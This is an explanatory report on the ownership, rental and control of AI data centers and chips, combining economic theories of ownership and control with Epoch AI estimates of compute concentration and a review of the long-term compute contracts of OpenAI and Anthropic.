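# Who Owns and Who Controls AI Data Centers and Chips

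## What does it mean to own, rent or control AI computing capacity?

Compute is the capacity to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and analysts usually measure it in chips or electrical power. Most of it is in data centers, which are large buildings that house servers and supply them with power and cooling. A company that wants compute can buy chips and put them in its own building or someone else's, or it can rent machines that another company owns and runs.

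The best-known developers of the most advanced AI models mostly rent their computing capacity. Other companies own the vast majority of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips and data centers. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. xAI was the one major exception among stand-alone developers until SpaceX acquired it.

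Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and technology companies (some counts add Oracle). CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer and smaller kind of company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Companies that supply computing capacity often rent it from others too. Microsoft rents some machines from neoclouds and then rents them to its own clients, and Meta has signed deals to rent from both Google and CoreWeave.

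### The layers of a data center

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that run specialized AI chips and share either a hardware owner or a facility operator. The definition allows either because the owner and operator are often different companies. A large site has about six layers, and a different party can hold each one.

| Layer | What it consists of | Who usually holds it |
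|---|---|---|
| Land | The site and its permits | A data center developer, or a hyperscaler building for itself |
| Grid connection | The substation and the agreement to draw power, sometimes with generators on site | The developer, with the local utility on the other side of the agreement |
| Building | The shell, cooling and backup power | The developer, often together with outside investors |
| Chips | Servers and the network that joins them | A cloud company, or a company set up only to hold them |
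| Cloud software | The control plane: software that assigns machines to users and starts, stops and monitors their work | The cloud company |
| AI model | The trained system and the data behind it | The AI developer |

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, a different company fills nearly every role. Robb (2025) writes in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* that Lancium's role is limited to finding the land and providing the power infrastructure. Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an industry directory entry, lists AEP Texas as the utility and reports that Crusoe built eight buildings on Lancium's campus and leases them to Oracle. The electricity comes from both on-site gas generation and the grid, according to Epoch AI.

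According to the commentator M.G. Siegler's summary of a press report, the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment fund Primary Digital Infrastructure are part-owners of the buildings, JPMorgan is the lender, and Oracle's lease runs for 15 years. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the chips' combined capacity at about one million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated 8-bit throughput.

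Accounts also differ on who the developer is, with Robb naming Lancium and Siegler naming Crusoe. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a second site about 20 kilometers away, still under construction in July 2026, where Vantage is the developer, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI is the user. The answer to who owns these sites depends on which layer is meant. In its data on sites, Epoch AI uses "owner" for the company that owns the AI hardware, even if that company neither owns nor operates the facility.

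### Owners who do not control

Even within a single layer, "owning" covers several things that different parties can hold. Title is the legal claim to an asset, and the company that holds it is the nominal owner. Possession is physical custody. A company that rents colocation space (room, power and cooling in another firm's data center) has title to its servers, while the landlord's staff guard the building. Use is the right to run work on the machines, and income is the right to what they earn. Control is the power to decide what happens to the machines.

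In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), the economist Gardiner Means distinguished income from control. His standard case is a child who inherits a business, where the child has the interests in it and a guardian has the powers over it. Means also noted that the legal meaning of ownership differs from the everyday one. Henry Ford could point to the factories he "owned", but in law they belonged to a corporation whose shares he and his family held.

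Berle and Means (1932) applied the distinction to large companies in *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, a chapter of *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. The book became the classic account of shareholders who own a company but do not run it. They separated three functions: having interests in an enterprise, having power over it, and acting on its behalf. A nineteenth-century factory owner typically had the interests and the power, and hired managers to act. In the large corporation, shareholders kept the interests while the power moved elsewhere, often to the managers.

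Suppose the people who control a company hold 60 percent of its shares and sell it a property at a price that gives them a $1 million profit at the company's expense. Their shares lose $600,000 of value, so they are still $400,000 ahead, and the other shareholders lose $400,000. The smaller the controlling group's stake, the more it gains from such a deal.

A small investment can also control much larger assets. Means traced how the Van Sweringen brothers used a chain of holding companies to control eight major American railroads, with combined assets of over $2 billion, on an investment of less than $20 million. At most links, they held just over half of the voting shares, or a large minority, in a company that in turn held the next one. Data center finance also stacks companies on top of one another, so a percentage stake is weak evidence of who makes the decisions.

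The comparison is limited because Berle and Means were writing about thousands of scattered shareholders, none of whom had much reason to challenge management. A data center venture may have two or three investors with good lawyers, who can bargain for vetoes before investing. Whether they have those vetoes depends on the contracts they signed.

### The decisions a contract leaves open

For Berle and Means, an owner is the party with the interests, whether or not it has any say. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, by contrast "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control". They reason that no contract can cover everything, because it is too costly to list every event that might occur and what each side must then do. A contract therefore grants some specific rights and leaves other decisions open. Grossman and Hart call the rights to make those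 remaining decisions residual rights of control, and in their account the owner of the asset holds them.

In their simplest case, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then wants more because the book sells well. If the contract doesn't cover a further print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture, Hart (2017), *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives a fuller example. A power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, coal with a high ash content turns out to be cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not rule it out. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, since the plant has no good alternative nearby. Managers who foresaw this might have built the plant farther away, between several mines, and paid more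 for transport, or they might have bought the mine. But a mine manager who becomes an employee has less reason to look for better ways of running the mine.

An AI developer that has built its software and schedules around one cluster of machines is in a similar position to the power plant. Suppose its contract with a cloud company fixes the number of chips and the price but has no clause on whether the cloud company may move the developer's work to another building. Under Grossman and Hart's rule, the cloud company decides, and the developer would have to pay it not to move the work.

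Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset as the right to exclude other people from it. In their example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that one rich customer values at 240, and can practice it only on a particular luxury yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later split the gain equally with the skipper and the customer. The chef's share would be 80, which is less than the training cost, so the chef does not train. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and gets no share. The chef then gets half, or 120, and trains. The chef's decision changes only because the right to exclude the chef from the yacht has moved from the skipper to the customer.

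Hart and Moore add, in a footnote, that the right to make decisions about an asset and the right to its profits often go together but don't have to. A firm that wants only a share of the profits can get it by contract.

In Grossman and Hart's definition, the owner keeps the rights it "has not voluntarily given away", so a company that leases out its chips for their whole working life and assigns every important decision to the customer or operator may keep little besides the title. Hart also points out that buying the mine would be worth little if its manager were irreplaceable. The same holds for a cluster that only one company's engineers know how to run.

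Economists also dispute the theory's foundations. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that fully rational parties could write procedures into a contract that would make it irrelevant who owns the asset. Hart concedes that the logic is hard to escape, but he knows of no contract that uses such procedures and concludes that real parties are not fully rational. Either way, working out who controls compute starts with reading the contract and then asking who decides whatever it omits.

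### Six questions about control

"Control" is too broad a word to test, so it helps to break it into separate powers over the machines.

- Who can use them, in the sense of running its own work on them?
- Who can exclude others? This is the one right that Hart and Moore give to the owner.
- Who can stop them, whether by suspending an account, shutting down a job or cutting the power?
- Who can inspect them, and see what is running or at least how much? Grossman and Hart allow that a right to audit may itself be one of the decisions a contract leaves open.
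- Who can reassign them to another customer or another purpose?
- Who can sell them? A firm that has pledged a machine to a lender as collateral (property the lender may take if the loan goes unpaid) may need the lender's permission, an example Grossman and Hart use to show that ownership is never absolute.

Each question has a legal version and a practical one. A technician with administrator access may be able to halt a job that a contract protects, and a company with a clear right to inspect may have no way of doing so. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) draws a similar distinction for nations and regions between legal sovereignty, which is a matter of jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, and operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. For data centers, operational control is the practical ability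 to decide what the machines run, for whom, and whether they run at all.

Control of computing capacity can also change with circumstances. In ordinary times, it follows the contracts and the daily routine of whoever runs the site. In a debt contract, as Hart describes it, the borrower keeps control as long as it pays, and control passes to the lender when it misses a payment. Control can also shift before then. Hart cites a study of venture capital contracts by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that investors often gain voting or board control once a company's earnings or net worth falls below a set level, even without a missed payment.

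In an emergency, a government with no part in the daily running of a site may have the final say over it. Grossman and Hart's definition makes an exception for whatever the government has "taken by force", but governments can also intervene without going that far. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials, services and facilities.

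### An invented campus

In a hypothetical example, a developer buys farmland in the United States, signs an agreement with the local utility for 200 megawatts, and builds two powered shells, which are finished buildings with electricity connected but no computers. The developer keeps ownership of the buildings and leases them for 15 years to a joint venture owned 80 percent by an investment company and 20 percent by a cloud company. The cloud company manages the venture from day to day, but the investment company must approve any new borrowing and any sale of the business.

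The joint venture buys the chips through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up to keep one project's assets and debts separate from those of its sponsors. A bank lends the SPV most of the purchase price and takes the chips as collateral. The SPV then leases the chips to the cloud company, which installs its control plane and employs the engineers.

An AI developer rents all the capacity from the cloud company for five years. Its contract is take-or-pay, so it owes the fee whether or not it uses the machines. It trains its models there and keeps the rights to those models.

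The last party is a foreign government's fund. It holds 15 percent of the investment company, which gives it an indirect 12 percent interest in the joint venture. It receives quarterly financial reports but has no seat on the venture's board.

Payments follow the same chain in reverse. The AI developer pays the cloud company, which pays the SPV for the chips. The SPV repays the bank and passes what is left to the joint venture, which pays rent to the landlord and splits the remainder 80/20. None of the agreements has a clause on what happens to machines that the AI developer has paid for but left idle.

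## How concentrated is AI compute, and how does the answer change with who is counted?

Five companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. The five AI developers with the largest supply use about 38 percent of operational compute, and the three of them that are not part of a hyperscaler use about 22 percent. All three figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 and cover largely the same machines.

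The chips at the invented campus can be attributed to different parties depending on the method of counting. Counting by owner attributes them to the cloud company, although an SPV holds the title. Counting by user attributes them to the AI developer. Counting by investor would attribute 80 percent to the investment company and 20 percent to the cloud company, with the foreign government's fund holding 12 of those 80 percentage points. Counting by location makes all of them American.

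### Counting by owner

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had 71 percent of AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI calculates these shares by counting chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and converting them to H100-equivalents.

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works mainly from revenue. It estimates each vendor's sales and then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, has said several times that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among the companies and checks the split against each company's capital spending.

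Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center sales in 2024. If that figure had held through 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the figure to about 13 percent. It also adds 3 to 6 percent to the hyperscalers' chip counts, because the largest buyers pay less per chip.

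Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, need no such division, since Google was their only owner through 2025. They also make Google the largest owner of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, of which almost 4 million are TPUs. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch AI's figures for the others as just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Together the five companies own about 14.2 million, or 71 percent of a world total of about 20 million.

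Other pages give lower shares. When Epoch AI first announced the data, it wrote that the five companies held "about two-thirds", up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024, and Network World reported "more than 60%". Most of the difference comes from a correction. On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from its category for all other owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. With the five companies at 14.2 million, lowering the total from 21 million to 20 million raises their share from 68 to 71 percent.

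The share also depends on which companies and chips are counted. Without Oracle, it falls to about 66 percent. Epoch AI's documentation puts the five companies' share at "around 60%", but that figure is for Nvidia compute only and excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

The estimated world total has also changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36 percent, and in March it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published figures. A change of a few percentage points between editions is therefore not evidence that ownership has shifted. The rise from 63 to 71 percent is more reliable because both numbers come from the same edition.

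Measuring compute in H100-equivalents adds some error because the unit reflects a chip's rated speed, and Epoch AI notes that chips with the same rating can differ in memory and software. Google's lead depends on the conversion more than anyone else's position does, because about three-quarters of its fleet is TPUs.

### Counting by user

A count by owner attributes almost no compute to OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, instead estimates how much compute five developers had for research, training and running their models in December 2025. Epoch AI counts machines as used if they were available to a developer, and does not estimate how many sat idle.

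To turn these estimates into shares, the total has to count only running chips, because chips can take weeks or months to get from the vendor into a working data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that vendors had sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The table shows ownership as a share of the 20 million sold and use as a share of the 16 million estimated to be running.

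| Company | Chips it owns (million H100-equivalents) | Share of chips sold | Compute its AI developer uses: median and 90% interval (million H100-equivalents) | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | about 5 | 25% | 1.583 (1.008–2.549) | 10% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% | no estimate | – |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 13% | no estimate | – |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | about 2.25 | 11% | 0.996 (0.606–1.638) | 6% |
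| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% | no estimate | – |
| OpenAI | almost none | 0% | 1.743 (1.251–2.185) | 11% |
| Anthropic | almost none | 0% | 1.190 (0.842–1.717) | 7% |
| xAI | about 0.55 | 3% | 0.615 (0.551–0.700) | 4% |
| **Five hyperscalers** | about 14.2 | 71% | – | – |
| **Five developers** | – | – | 6.127 | 38% |
| **OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI** | about 0.55 | 3% | 3.548 | 22% |

The largest owner has a quarter of the world's AI compute, and the largest user has about a ninth. Most of the compute that the five developers do not use probably goes to other companies' language models, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and uses such as image generation, biology and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

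These shares depend heavily on the assumption about installation. With 12 million chips running instead of 16 million, the three developers outside the hyperscalers would have about 30 percent. The five together would have 51 percent, but that figure is too high because slower installation would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips, and Epoch AI derives its estimates for their AI labs from their fleets. Using Epoch AI's two-quarter values for both companies lowers the five-developer total to about 5.6 million, or 47 percent. In May, Epoch AI judged that the five probably had less than half.

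The intervals are also wide. Adding the low ends of all five estimates gives 4.3 million and adding the high ends gives 8.8 million, or 27 to 55 percent of the 16 million. The plausible range is narrower, because the five estimates are unlikely to all be off in the same direction.

### How the user estimates work

OpenAI is the easiest to estimate, because it is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time in electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with some delay for installation. An H100 needs about 1,275 watts of server power and the newer GB200 about 1,833, so the mix and the total power determine the number of chips of each type. Multiplying the number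 of each type by its rated speed gives 1.743 million H100-equivalents.

The main doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computers or the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 10 percent chance that it covers the whole site, which would cut the estimate to just over 1 million. As a separate check, Epoch AI took the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, converted it to a year-end rate, and divided by market prices per chip-hour. This gave 1.64 million, close to the estimate from power.

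Anthropic had not published its power capacity, so Epoch AI's estimate relies on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. That figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from a rival, and Epoch AI allows a larger error for it. How far Anthropic trailed OpenAI depends on the measure. It had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity but about two-thirds of its H100-equivalents, because roughly half of its fleet consisted of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. It spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

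Epoch AI estimates the compute used by the labs inside Google and Meta by starting with the parent company's fleet. About 69 percent of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, or 3.4 million, were probably running. Google has said that half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's models account for 35 percent of the cloud half, mostly through sales of Gemini to businesses, and 57 percent of the other half. That comes to 46 percent of the running fleet, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

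The same steps give Meta's lab about 52 percent of 1.7 million running H100-equivalents, plus a small amount of rented capacity. Neither company publishes how it divides compute between its AI lab and its other businesses, and Epoch AI calls its own percentage for Meta "vibe-sy".

xAI has the narrowest interval, because most of its compute was in two data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has published chip counts for them. Even so, Epoch AI's pages differ a little, with 615,000 in the September announcement and 635,000 in the documentation. It's unclear whether part of a second batch of chips at Colossus 2 was already running in December.

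### Choices that move the result

Epoch AI uses "ownership" to describe which companies control the world's compute, not who holds legal title. It assigns chips "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", and when a chip has several plausible owners or users, it has to pick one.

| Case | Credited in the owner count | Credited in the user count | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in a joint venture | The technology company | The developer that uses them | All of Colossus 2, about 0.28 million H100-equivalents, goes to xAI |
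| Chips that a developer rents | The cloud company | The developer | About 2.9 million H100-equivalents move to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Models that a cloud company hosts and sells | The cloud company | Anthropic, but not OpenAI | 10–25% of a developer's estimate |
| A parent company's fleet | The parent | Only the part that goes to its AI lab | Counting whole fleets would lift the five developers from 38% to about 54% |
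| Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | The foreign owner | Nobody, as the count covers US developers only | Unknown |

Outside investors own part of Colossus 2 and will own part of Hyperion, a data center that Meta is building. Epoch AI counts all of Colossus 2 as xAI's "for simplicity". That is reasonable if xAI decides what the machines do, but whether it does depends on the venture's agreement, and that can't be learned from a chip count.

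Crediting rented chips to the cloud company that owns them can understate how much compute a hyperscaler can use. CoreWeave owned about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72 percent of its revenue that year. Epoch AI counts those chips as CoreWeave's.

The owner count and the user count can also change separately. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX, xAI's new parent. That deal moves compute from xAI to Anthropic in the user count but doesn't change the owner count. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic could own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs Broadcom produces in 2026. If Google had bought those chips and rented them to Anthropic, they would count as Google's in the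 owner count, but the user count would be the same.

Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI assigns this compute according to the developers' accounting. Anthropic pays for the compute and records all the revenue, so the machines count as Anthropic's and make up roughly 10 percent of its total. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent machines at Microsoft and recorded only 20 percent of the revenue, so they do not count as OpenAI's. Including them could raise OpenAI's estimated share by up to about 25 percent, from 11 to 14 percent of running compute.

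But the accounts are a weak guide to control. Epoch AI points out that a developer may be unable to move such machines to its own research. A count of operational control would therefore list them under the cloud company in both cases.

The answer changes most with how a parent company's fleet is counted. Crediting Google's and Meta's entire running fleets to their AI labs would raise the five-developer total from 6.1 million to about 8.7 million, but it would count some machines twice, because Google rents part of its fleet to Anthropic. The lower figure may still understate what the two labs could use, because Google and Meta, unlike OpenAI, could move more of their own machines to their labs without asking an outside owner.

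Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share of the computing power of chips sold at just over 5 percent, less than that of any one of the top US hyperscalers. This figure excludes chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates separately at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, or up to 8 percent of the world total. It also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so a chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle outside China counts as Oracle's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts chips by user, but it covers only the largest US developers so far and doesn't measure Chinese companies' use.

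### Counting by government

A government can have a claim on compute because the machines are on its territory, because one of its companies owns them, or because it paid for them. Each basis gives a different count.

The United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The study adds that many of these machines are available remotely through cloud services, so their location does not determine who uses them. By the owner's home country, the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI alone give the United States about 78 percent, compared with 5 percent for China.

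China's two figures come from different samples, one of large computing clusters and the other of all chips sold, so the gap between them does not measure Chinese firms' holdings. Epoch AI's owner data does not cover location, and US hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad. An American company's chips abroad would count toward the host country by location and toward the United States by ownership.

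Public funding is harder to count. The nearest figure is for what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", a marketing term for computing projects that governments outside the United States support to strengthen their countries' AI capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that these projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies, many of them neoclouds, appear to own most of the machines, so the figure does not measure the share of chips that went to governments. Nvidia has named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main countries where sovereign AI customers are based.

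The share that states themselves own is therefore probably well below 15 percent, and Epoch AI gives no estimate of it. Its "China" category covers companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese state. A government that sponsors a project may still gain some power over it through grant conditions or a promise of capacity, but the sales figures don't show whether it has.

### Why there is no count by investor

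No comparable count by investor exists, and the data behind the owner count could not produce one. Vendors' revenue and buyers' capital spending are evidence of who bought the chips, but much weaker evidence of whose money paid for them. Epoch AI recommends against using its figures to work out what companies own in a financial sense, since outside investors may own part of a data center and a lender may hold chips as collateral.

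Even with better records, the count would depend on how to treat investors who put money into different layers. Many hyperscale data centers are in buildings that belong to someone else. Synergy Research Group figures reported by Network World, which cover data centers of all kinds, show that hyperscalers built and own the sites that hold 60 percent of their capacity. Investors who financed the other 40 percent have a stake in the buildings but may have none in the chips. A cloud company's shareholders have an interest in every machine it owns, and a fund that holds its shares and also invested in one of its joint ventures would be counted twice.

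Loans also complicate the count. On the invented campus, counting by who provided the money would credit the bank with most of the chips, even though it cannot run anything on them, while counting by who owns shares would credit it with none.

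## What do long-term contracts give AI developers, and what do cloud companies keep?

A developer that rents its machines has only the powers its contracts give it, and a count of chips does not show what those are. The largest compute contracts run for up to ten years and are worth more than $100 billion each. Companies rarely publish them, but a company that sells shares to the American public must describe its important contracts in a prospectus, and investors can sue it if the description is misleading. SpaceX published a prospectus in May 2026 and Anthropic in October, so both have publicly described the deal between them.

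### The main clauses

In a large compute contract, the cloud company sets capacity aside and the developer promises to pay for it. Other clauses cover who may end the contract early, who may interrupt the service, and what happens when one side's circumstances change.

| Clause | What it means | Which party it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity | The cloud company must keep a set number of chips, or amount of power, for the developer | The developer |
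| Take-or-pay | The developer owes the fee even if the machines sit idle | The cloud company |
| Term | The contract binds both sides for a fixed period | The side that has fewer alternatives |
| Exclusivity | The developer may buy only from this supplier | The cloud company |
| Right of first refusal | Before buying elsewhere, the developer must let this supplier match the offer | The cloud company, though less than exclusivity does |
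| Priority in shortage | If there is not enough capacity for everyone, this customer is served before others | The customer that has it |
| Suspension | The cloud company may halt service, for example over unpaid bills or a security threat | The cloud company |
| Acceptable use | The developer may not run certain kinds of work | The cloud company |
| Subletting | The developer may rent its unused capacity to others | The developer; a ban favors the cloud company |
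| Termination | One or both sides may leave early, with or without a fee | The side that can more easily replace the other |
| Change of control | One side may end the contract if the other gets a new owner | The side that has the right |

Whether a long-term contract mainly protects the developer or the cloud company depends on the supply of chips. When chips are scarce, a cloud company that loses a customer can quickly find another, perhaps at a higher price, so the contract mostly protects the developer. When chips are plentiful, the developer could rent them for less elsewhere, so it protects the cloud company.

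Suspension can hurt a developer faster than termination. Ending a contract usually requires weeks or months of notice, but a cloud company with a broad right to suspend may be able to stop the service as soon as it believes the customer has broken the rules. A developer can limit this risk by bargaining for a narrow list of reasons for suspension, time to fix the problem, and an outside party to decide whether a breach occurred.

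On the invented campus, no clause covers machines that the AI developer has paid for but left idle. Under Grossman and Hart's rule, the cloud company decides what to do with them. It has promised to reserve the capacity, so it can't rent the machines to someone else for a year, but it may still be able to run other customers' short jobs on them overnight and collect a second fee for the same hours. With a right to sublet, the developer could earn that money itself, but a cloud company has good reason to refuse because the developer would then compete with it for customers.

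### OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. The exclusivity came to mean that OpenAI had to get its computing capacity from Microsoft and that other cloud companies could not sell access to OpenAI's models.

Microsoft gave up its power over OpenAI's purchases in two steps. In January 2025, on the day OpenAI announced the Stargate project, Microsoft said its exclusivity on new capacity had been replaced by a right of first refusal. In October 2025, it gave up that right too, in an agreement that committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

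Microsoft's exclusivity over sales lasted longer. After October 2025, Azure was still the only cloud on which OpenAI could offer its API, the interface that other companies use to build products on its models. When the two companies renegotiated again in April 2026, OpenAI became free to sell all its products through other clouds, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, became non-exclusive.

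Microsoft lost its say over where OpenAI rents machines, but OpenAI committed to buy a large amount from Microsoft. A minimum purchase protects a supplier's revenue even when the customer rents its additional machines elsewhere. The change let OpenAI use suppliers such as Oracle, whose chips at Abilene would have required Microsoft's agreement under the original terms.

### Anthropic's suppliers

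Anthropic buys from several suppliers, but it calls Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in a funding announcement republished by its investor GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. The contracts differ most in how firmly they bind each side. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports the minimums Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft according to its amended prospectus. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) gives sums from an earlier draft for TPUs leased through Broadcom and for the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda.

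| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Mostly none, except after a serious breach that goes uncorrected |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | A material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | – | Mostly none, except after a serious breach that goes uncorrected |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
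| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | 2033 (Nscale), 2034 (Lambda) | Some of the Lambda contract ends if Lambda cannot lease a building |
| Broadcom | Over $160 billion | Five-year leases | – |

The amounts are not directly comparable, because some are minimums and others are maximums. Amazon's contract sets a minimum, so Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than $110 billion by April 2036, according to Mint's *Explained*. Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, Sean notes, so a supplier that builds late is also paid late.

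Published totals for all of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. The lower figure is from a Reuters report on a confidential draft, as summarized in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Reuters found that about 80 percent of that spending either could not be canceled or was owed regardless of use. The higher figure is from the amended prospectus of November 10, nine days before the shares began trading. It includes purchase and lease obligations of every kind, nearly all of them for computing.

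About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments is due after 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

Some of the capacity may never arrive. In its amendment of November 2, Anthropic disclosed that $213.8 billion of its commitments, nearly a quarter of the total at that time, either carried termination rights or depended on conditions such as the supplier finding financing, buildings or permits. The newsletter article *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives two examples. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic also warned investors that suppliers that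 depend on borrowed money might deliver late, raise the price or not deliver at all. Lenders to these suppliers often rely on the customer's contract when deciding whether to lend.

### Renting from SpaceX

Among Anthropic's largest agreements, only those with SpaceX let the supplier leave without a breach. In its May prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX wrote that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either party could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its headline total on those terms. The final prospectus in June added that neither side could give notice in the first three months. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's."

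By October, the deal had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The agreements could still be ended with 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods ending in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that they could end as early as the beginning of April and the end of May 2027. *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026) puts the dates about a month later. The estimates differ because Anthropic disclosed only the months in which the initial periods end, and each estimate assumes different days.

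SpaceX may therefore receive far less than the $120.5 billion. If either side gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 until the last contract ended.

The same exit clause allowed SpaceX to keep the contracts themselves out of public view. American companies must file any contract on which their business is "substantially dependent", and in May the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing these contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX replied that it was not substantially dependent on them because either party could leave, and if Anthropic did, SpaceX could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

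SpaceX had a reason to give that answer, which spared it from publishing the terms, and its later revenue makes the answer harder to accept. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, which separately disclosed $5.0 billion of short-term compute for the same quarter. A large share of revenue doesn't prove dependence if another company would take the chips at the same price. But a new customer would be harder to find at $3.1 billion a month than at the $1.25 billion a month SpaceX described to the regulator.

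### Does a dedicated campus amount to control?

Some developers have a whole site to themselves. Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, and *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* (Ji) describes the company's access to the site's more than 220,000 Nvidia chips as exclusive. Amazon's Rainier campus is dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models, according to Mint. Having exclusive use of a campus doesn't necessarily mean that a developer controls it.

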